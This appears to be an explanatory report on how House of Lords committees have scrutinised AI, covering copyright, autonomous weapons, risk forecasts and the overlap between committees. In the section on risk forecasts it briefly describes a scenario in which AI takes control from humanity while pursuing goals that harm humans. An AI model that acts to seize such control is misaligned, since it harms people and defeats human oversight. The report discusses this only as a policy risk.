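It also warned about regulatory capture, where an industry has so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. The government needed experts from the large AI companies because it had few of its own. Those companies could steer the government, perhaps without anyone meaning to, towards rules that only they could afford to follow. The committee wanted officials to have more technical training and to invite outside criticism of their policies. It also wanted competition to become an explicit aim of AI policy.

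The same concern shaped its view of open models, which anyone can download and modify. These models help smaller companies compete, but their developers can't recall them if they prove dangerous. The committee thought banning them would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. It asked the institute to find ways to track open models after release, and to review whether developers could safely publish all the components of some of them.

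### Computing and a government model

The committee asked for more computing power for researchers and smaller companies, and more help for university spin-out companies. It also asked ministers to study whether the government should have its own language model. It preferred to commission a model from an outside developer and run it on secure government computers, because a standard commercial product seemed too risky for sensitive public work and building a model from scratch was beyond the government's skills.

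Later policy on computing moved closer to the committee's position, with a planned expansion of public supercomputers. The sovereign AI unit that Kendall described in 2026 invests in British companies. Even a successful investment would not by itself give the government a secure model to run, which is what the committee had in mind.

### How likely did the committee think a catastrophe was?

The committee made unusually definite forecasts for a parliamentary report. It expected the most immediate harm to come from criminals using AI to commit fraud, hack computers, make child abuse images and spread disinformation more easily. It then considered two much larger dangers.

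The first was a catastrophe that would kill thousands of people in the UK and do tens of billions of pounds of damage. The committee judged this "not likely" within three years, but did not rule it out. It considered three routes: a biological or chemical attack, very destructive cyber tools, and the failure of essential services that depend on AI. A model might help someone plan a biological attack, but the attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a good laboratory. The committee was less comfortable about the lack of warning signs. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it she knew of no agreed indicators of an approaching catastrophe.

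The second danger was existential, meaning that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. The committee thought it "almost certain" that this would not happen within three years, and "highly likely" that it would not within ten. This would require AI far more capable than the models of 2024. People would also have to give it control of important systems, or lose control of them, while it pursued goals that harmed humans. Witnesses disagreed widely about when AI might become that capable.

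The three years end on 2 February 2027. By early December 2026 AI had caused no disaster on either scale in the UK, so both short-term forecasts have held. This is only weak evidence that the committee judged the risk correctly, because even a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would usually not produce one. The committee's caveat about the next generation of models matters more now. Mian told the Lords Science and Technology Committee in March 2026 that the institute had found advanced models improving rapidly at cyber tasks, which can help attackers as well as defenders.

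The ten-year forecast, which runs until 2034, looks less secure than it did because it depended partly on human-level AI being far off, and progress since 2024 has made that much harder to assume. The committee wanted existential risk monitored without distracting ministers from opportunities and nearer dangers. Those priorities were reasonable for a three-year plan, but they were a poor reason to postpone work on controlling advanced AI, since that work might take many years.

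### Copyright, and the argument with ministers

Developers train AI models on writing, images and music, much of which is under copyright. Many developers argue that the law allows this, or should. The committee thought it unfair for developers to make large profits from other people's work without permission or payment. It asked the government to say whether existing law protected creators well enough and, if not, to change it. It also wanted creators to be able to check whether a developer had used their work.

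The government replied that it wanted both the creative industries and AI companies to flourish, but would not say how it thought copyright law applied to training. It had also abandoned an attempt to get both sides to agree a voluntary code. Baroness Stowell wrote back in May 2024 that the government's record on copyright was "inadequate and deteriorating". The committee objected that delay favours developers, who can carry on training their models while creators wait for an answer.

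The courts have not settled the question either. In November 2025 the High Court ruled mostly in favour of the AI company Stability AI in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. It did not decide whether training a model on copyrighted pictures in the UK is lawful, because Getty had dropped that part of its claim.

The committee's next AI report, *AI and creative technology scaleups: less talk, more action* (February 2025), argued that the UK is good at starting AI and creative technology companies but poor at helping them grow, so many sell to foreign buyers or move abroad. Baroness Stowell said in the House debate that the report was her last as chair (Parallel Parliament, *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2025).

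Under its next chair, Baroness Keeley, the committee returned to copyright in March 2026. By then the government had consulted on a new copyright exception that would let developers train models on any work they could lawfully obtain unless its owner had opted out. The committee urged ministers to reject the exception. It wanted developers to disclose what they train on and to pay for licences, which would make the companies that profit from the work responsible for seeking permission.

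## How is AI work divided among the committees, and where does it overlap?

Permanent committees in the House of Lords choose their own inquiries, and the Liaison Committee recommends which temporary committees to create, but nobody assigns AI subjects to them. The *Liaison Committee (Lords)* page lists co-ordination between the two Houses among the committee's duties, but not dividing subjects among Lords committees. As a result, several committees have examined AI companies and regulation, while few have spent much time on the dangers of the most advanced models.

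### Three decisions on an AI committee

In 2017 the House chose four subjects for temporary committees: AI; citizenship; political polling and digital media; and an Act on the rural environment. It probably chose a temporary committee for AI partly because the remit was so broad. No permanent committee covered economic, ethical and social questions together. The Communications Committee did not yet have "digital" in its title, and the Science and Technology Committee had just examined driverless cars, mainly for their economic benefits.

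In 2022, the House of Lords Liaison Committee explained why it had chosen AI in weapons as an inquiry topic. The Ministry of Defence had more than 200 research and development programmes related to AI. The ministry had promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets, but campaigners complained that it did not say how anyone would decide what was appropriate. UN talks had produced 11 guiding principles, none of them legally binding.

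The Liaison Committee also looked at other committees' work. The Lords International Relations and Defence Committee was finishing an inquiry into defence policy that touched on new technology. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had just begun one on governing AI and might look at defence. The Commons Defence Committee's plans left little room for overlap. The Liaison Committee noted that a new temporary committee would typically consult any others whose work might overlap with its own.

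The check for overlap with other committees was light. The form for proposing a topic asked peers how the inquiry would use members' expertise, cross departmental boundaries and finish on time, but not how it would fit with other committees' work. The selection criteria partly covered this.

The Liaison Committee chose AI in weapons and three other topics from 20 proposals, leaving no place for the usual review of an existing Act. Hansard (2022) records Lord Hodgson of Astley Abbotts asking why the committee thought there were "no lessons to be learned" that year. Lord Cormack wanted reviews of contentious laws to be almost automatic.

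Lord Rook's "Artificial intelligence and Society" was the AI proposal that the House of Lords Liaison Committee rejected at the last stage in 2025. The committee's *Agenda* (2025) listed him as the first presenter, but members, deliberating in private, chose childhood vaccination, national resilience, numeracy and the Domestic Abuse Act. In its record of the meeting, the committee gave no reason for leaving out AI.

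Lord Gardiner of Kimble did not mention AI either when he presented the choice to the House that December. He said the Liaison Committee had considered the balance of topics, expected legislation, and the work of government and of other committees in both Houses (Hansard, 2025). Other committees' work may have counted against Lord Rook's proposal, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights, on which he sat, was already examining how to regulate AI.

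The House later debated a very similar subject without a committee. On 5 June 2026 the Archbishop of Canterbury opened a debate on how AI affects human relationships and society (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Unlike a committee inquiry, a debate involves no witnesses and produces no recommendations that ministers have to answer.

By August 2026, the Liaison Committee had published nothing on its page about the committees for 2027. This was not late, as UK Parliament's *Special Inquiry Committee proposals 2026* (2025) shows that the previous round did not publicly begin until 17 September.

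### Defining an autonomous weapon

Three committees in turn tried to change how the government defines an autonomous weapon. In 2018 the Ministry of Defence used the word "autonomous" only for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any machine could have met that test, so a weapon might find and attack targets by itself and still not count as autonomous. This made it easier for ministers to say that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

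The 2018 AI committee thought this put the UK out of step with other countries. It asked the government to bring together military and AI experts to agree a new definition within eight months, but ministers refused. The Liaison Committee repeated the recommendation in its December 2020 follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*.

The ministry later made a partial concession by adopting NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" systems. NATO calls a system autonomous if it decides and acts to reach goals within set limits, even if its course of action is unpredictable. This definition requires much less of a system than understanding a commander's intent. But it describes systems in general, and in 2022 the House of Lords Liaison Committee noted that the ministry still had no working definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

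In 2023 the weapons committee said it was surprised that the Ministry of Defence had refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. It thought the government could write one that would remain valid as technology changed, and that the UK needed one to make policy and take a full part in international talks. The ministry refused again in early 2024 because it feared a definition would help those who wanted a ban.

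The Lords therefore got the ministry to drop its most restrictive wording, but not to say which weapons it considers autonomous. Much of the persistence came from Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2018 committee, returned for the follow-up, proposed the weapons committee and then sat on it. Work that a temporary committee leaves unfinished can easily lapse without a member like him.

### Replies, debates and follow-up

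The government answered all three major reports within about three months. The debates took longer and varied more.

| Report | Published | Government reply | Debate | Months to reply | Months to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI in the UK* | April 2018 | June 2018 | November 2018 | About 2 | About 7 |
| *Proceed with Caution* | December 2023 | February 2024 | April 2024 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 |
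| *Large language models and generative AI* | February 2024 | By May 2024 | November 2024 | Up to 3 | 9 to 10 |

The report on large language models waited longest for a debate, although its subject was changing fastest. The Lords debated it on 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate*, 2024). Because of the general election that July, Conservative ministers wrote the reply to the report and a Labour minister answered the debate. Debates were already slow in December 2022, when Baroness McIntosh of Pickering raised the backlog of committee reports waiting for one. Hansard records Lord Gardiner replying that he had secured five debates and was looking for more.

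What happens after the debate depends more on the type of committee. The Liaison Committee held a single evidence session to follow up the 2018 committee's work, 32 months after that committee's report. In *No Room for Complacency*, it told ministers to stop discussing what the ethics of AI should be and start putting them into practice. It called for a cabinet committee on AI, whose first task would be to commission a five-year strategy, and an AI training course for regulators. The follow-up ended with a government response and a letter from the science minister, both listed on the Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page.

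As a permanent committee, the Communications and Digital Committee could act much sooner, and it challenged ministers on copyright three months after its report. But it could also turn to other subjects, and its later reports were about company growth and copyright, not the catastrophic risks it had made forecasts about in 2024.

### Peers who sat on more than one committee

Shared members can carry knowledge from one committee to another. Besides Lord Clement-Jones, the clearest case is Lord Holmes of Richmond, who sat on the 2018 committee and now sits on Communications and Digital. In June 2026 he opened a debate by calling for a law on AI that would cover every sector. Lord McNally, who spoke next, said that both of them had benefited from their committee's hearings on AI (Hansard, 2026).

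The Joint Committee on Human Rights also has links to other committees. Its members include Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee when it published *Technology rules?* (2022), a report on AI and other new tools in policing and the courts. The transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists her and Lord Rook among those present when the committee questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 25 February 2026. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, attended as a guest.

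The Science and Technology Committee had weaker links to the two temporary AI committees when it questioned Peter Kyle about AI in November 2024. None of the twelve peers listed in its transcript, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024), had served on either one.

Where links exist, the rotation rule can break them. The House applies the rule every January, and in 2026 it needed 29 motions to rotate members and set up the year's temporary committees, according to Hansard's *Built Environment Committee Debate* (2026).

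### Subjects that several committees have covered

The clearest duplication is between the two permanent committees' 2025 reports on helping British technology firms grow, which came out nine months apart and dealt with much the same problem. A joint inquiry could have saved witnesses some time and given ministers one set of recommendations to answer, though two reports may have shown that the concern was widespread.

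The overlap on computing is easier to justify. The government has adopted much larger plans since the Communications and Digital Committee asked for more capacity in 2024, so the Science and Technology Committee had good reason to examine the subject again.

The committees that examined skills were looking at different people, so their inquiries overlapped less than the shared topic suggests. The 2018 committee wanted more PhD places and visas, and the weapons committee wanted the Ministry of Defence to offer better pay. In the same round that produced the weapons committee, the House set up a committee on the education of 11- to 16-year-olds, including the skills they would need for a digital economy. A single AI committee might have said little about schools.

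Ministers have had to explain the same policies to several committees. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, gave evidence on AI and copyright on 13 January 2026, according to UK Parliament. Narayan, from the same department, appeared before the human rights committee six weeks later, and Kendall gave evidence to the Science and Technology Committee on 3 March. The committees asked different questions, but regulation came up in all three sessions.

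The committees have reached different conclusions about regulation. The 2018 committee trusted existing regulators, and in 2024 Communications and Digital still opposed a broad new law. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal position "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators dealt with some harms but nobody co-ordinated them, so people could be harmed without any means of redress. It also thought developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations using their systems. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and employers' use of AI to flag workers for discipline.

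The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new AI law and a single regulator to enforce it. Its chair, the MP Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026) that no country yet had an approach "fit for purpose". Some of the disagreement with the Lords committees is due to timing, because AI is more capable and far more widely used than it was in 2018. The committees also started from different problems, and one concerned with people who need redress is more likely to want a regulator than one worried about deterring small companies.

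### Who examines the most advanced AI?

No Lords committee now appears to focus mainly on the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable models), though both permanent committees could examine them under their remits. The Communications and Digital Committee last did so at length in 2024. The Science and Technology Committee has asked ministers only a few questions about them, during wider sessions.

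The most detailed recent work comes from the Commons. On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by the UK's AI Security Institute and senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes this as the start of a long-term inquiry.

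Five weeks later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which warned that frontier models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The report identified ten gaps in the UK's rules, including the lack of legal powers to access models and stop dangerous work, the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and the lack of controls on training and on how companies use models internally. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had called for mandatory safety tests in 2024, but the Commons committee went well beyond testing before release.

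Peers can still ask about frontier AI in the chamber. In January 2026 Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town asked how the government was preparing for rapidly advancing AI. The minister, Lord Leong, pointed to the AI Security Institute and to plans for computing, start-ups and skills (Hansard, 2026).

In October 2026, Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the House's procedures could keep up with AI, and whether it would pilot a recurring question or other form of scrutiny on the subject. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede replied that the Procedure and Privileges Committee had no plans for one but was open to proposals (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said peers could already use topical and written questions, and could ask for an urgent answer through a Private Notice Question.

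He was right that peers can raise a new development quickly, but the methods they have do not let a committee question a company's engineers for an hour or compare a minister's answer with what the AI Security Institute says. A regular question on AI would not do so either, though scrutiny would no longer depend on whichever peer happened to ask.

### One AI committee, or several?

Supporters of a dedicated committee can point to the weapons definition, which the Lords pursued for years largely through one peer's efforts. Permanent members could build up technical knowledge, compare what ministers told them from year to year, and follow a subject such as model testing from a company's laboratory to the regulator, whichever department was responsible. The committee would also be the obvious one to examine frontier risk, and could give it more time than a few questions to ministers allow, since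 even a temporary inquiry typically holds about twenty hour-long evidence sessions.

But much of what matters about AI depends on where people use it. For its NHS inquiry, the Science and Technology Committee needed to understand hospital budgets at least as well as algorithms. The weapons committee needed former defence ministers and officers. A single AI committee would have to learn each of these fields in turn, or focus on the technology and leave its uses to others. It would also need staff and members that the House could use elsewhere.

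The committee Lord Rook proposed would have been temporary, so it would not have solved the problem of continuity. For hospitals, weapons and copyright, the present arrangement has mostly worked, despite some duplication. Frontier AI is different because the models, the companies' promises and the evidence of danger can all change within a few months. It needs a permanent committee that returns to it regularly, and either of the two existing permanent committees could do this under its current remit.
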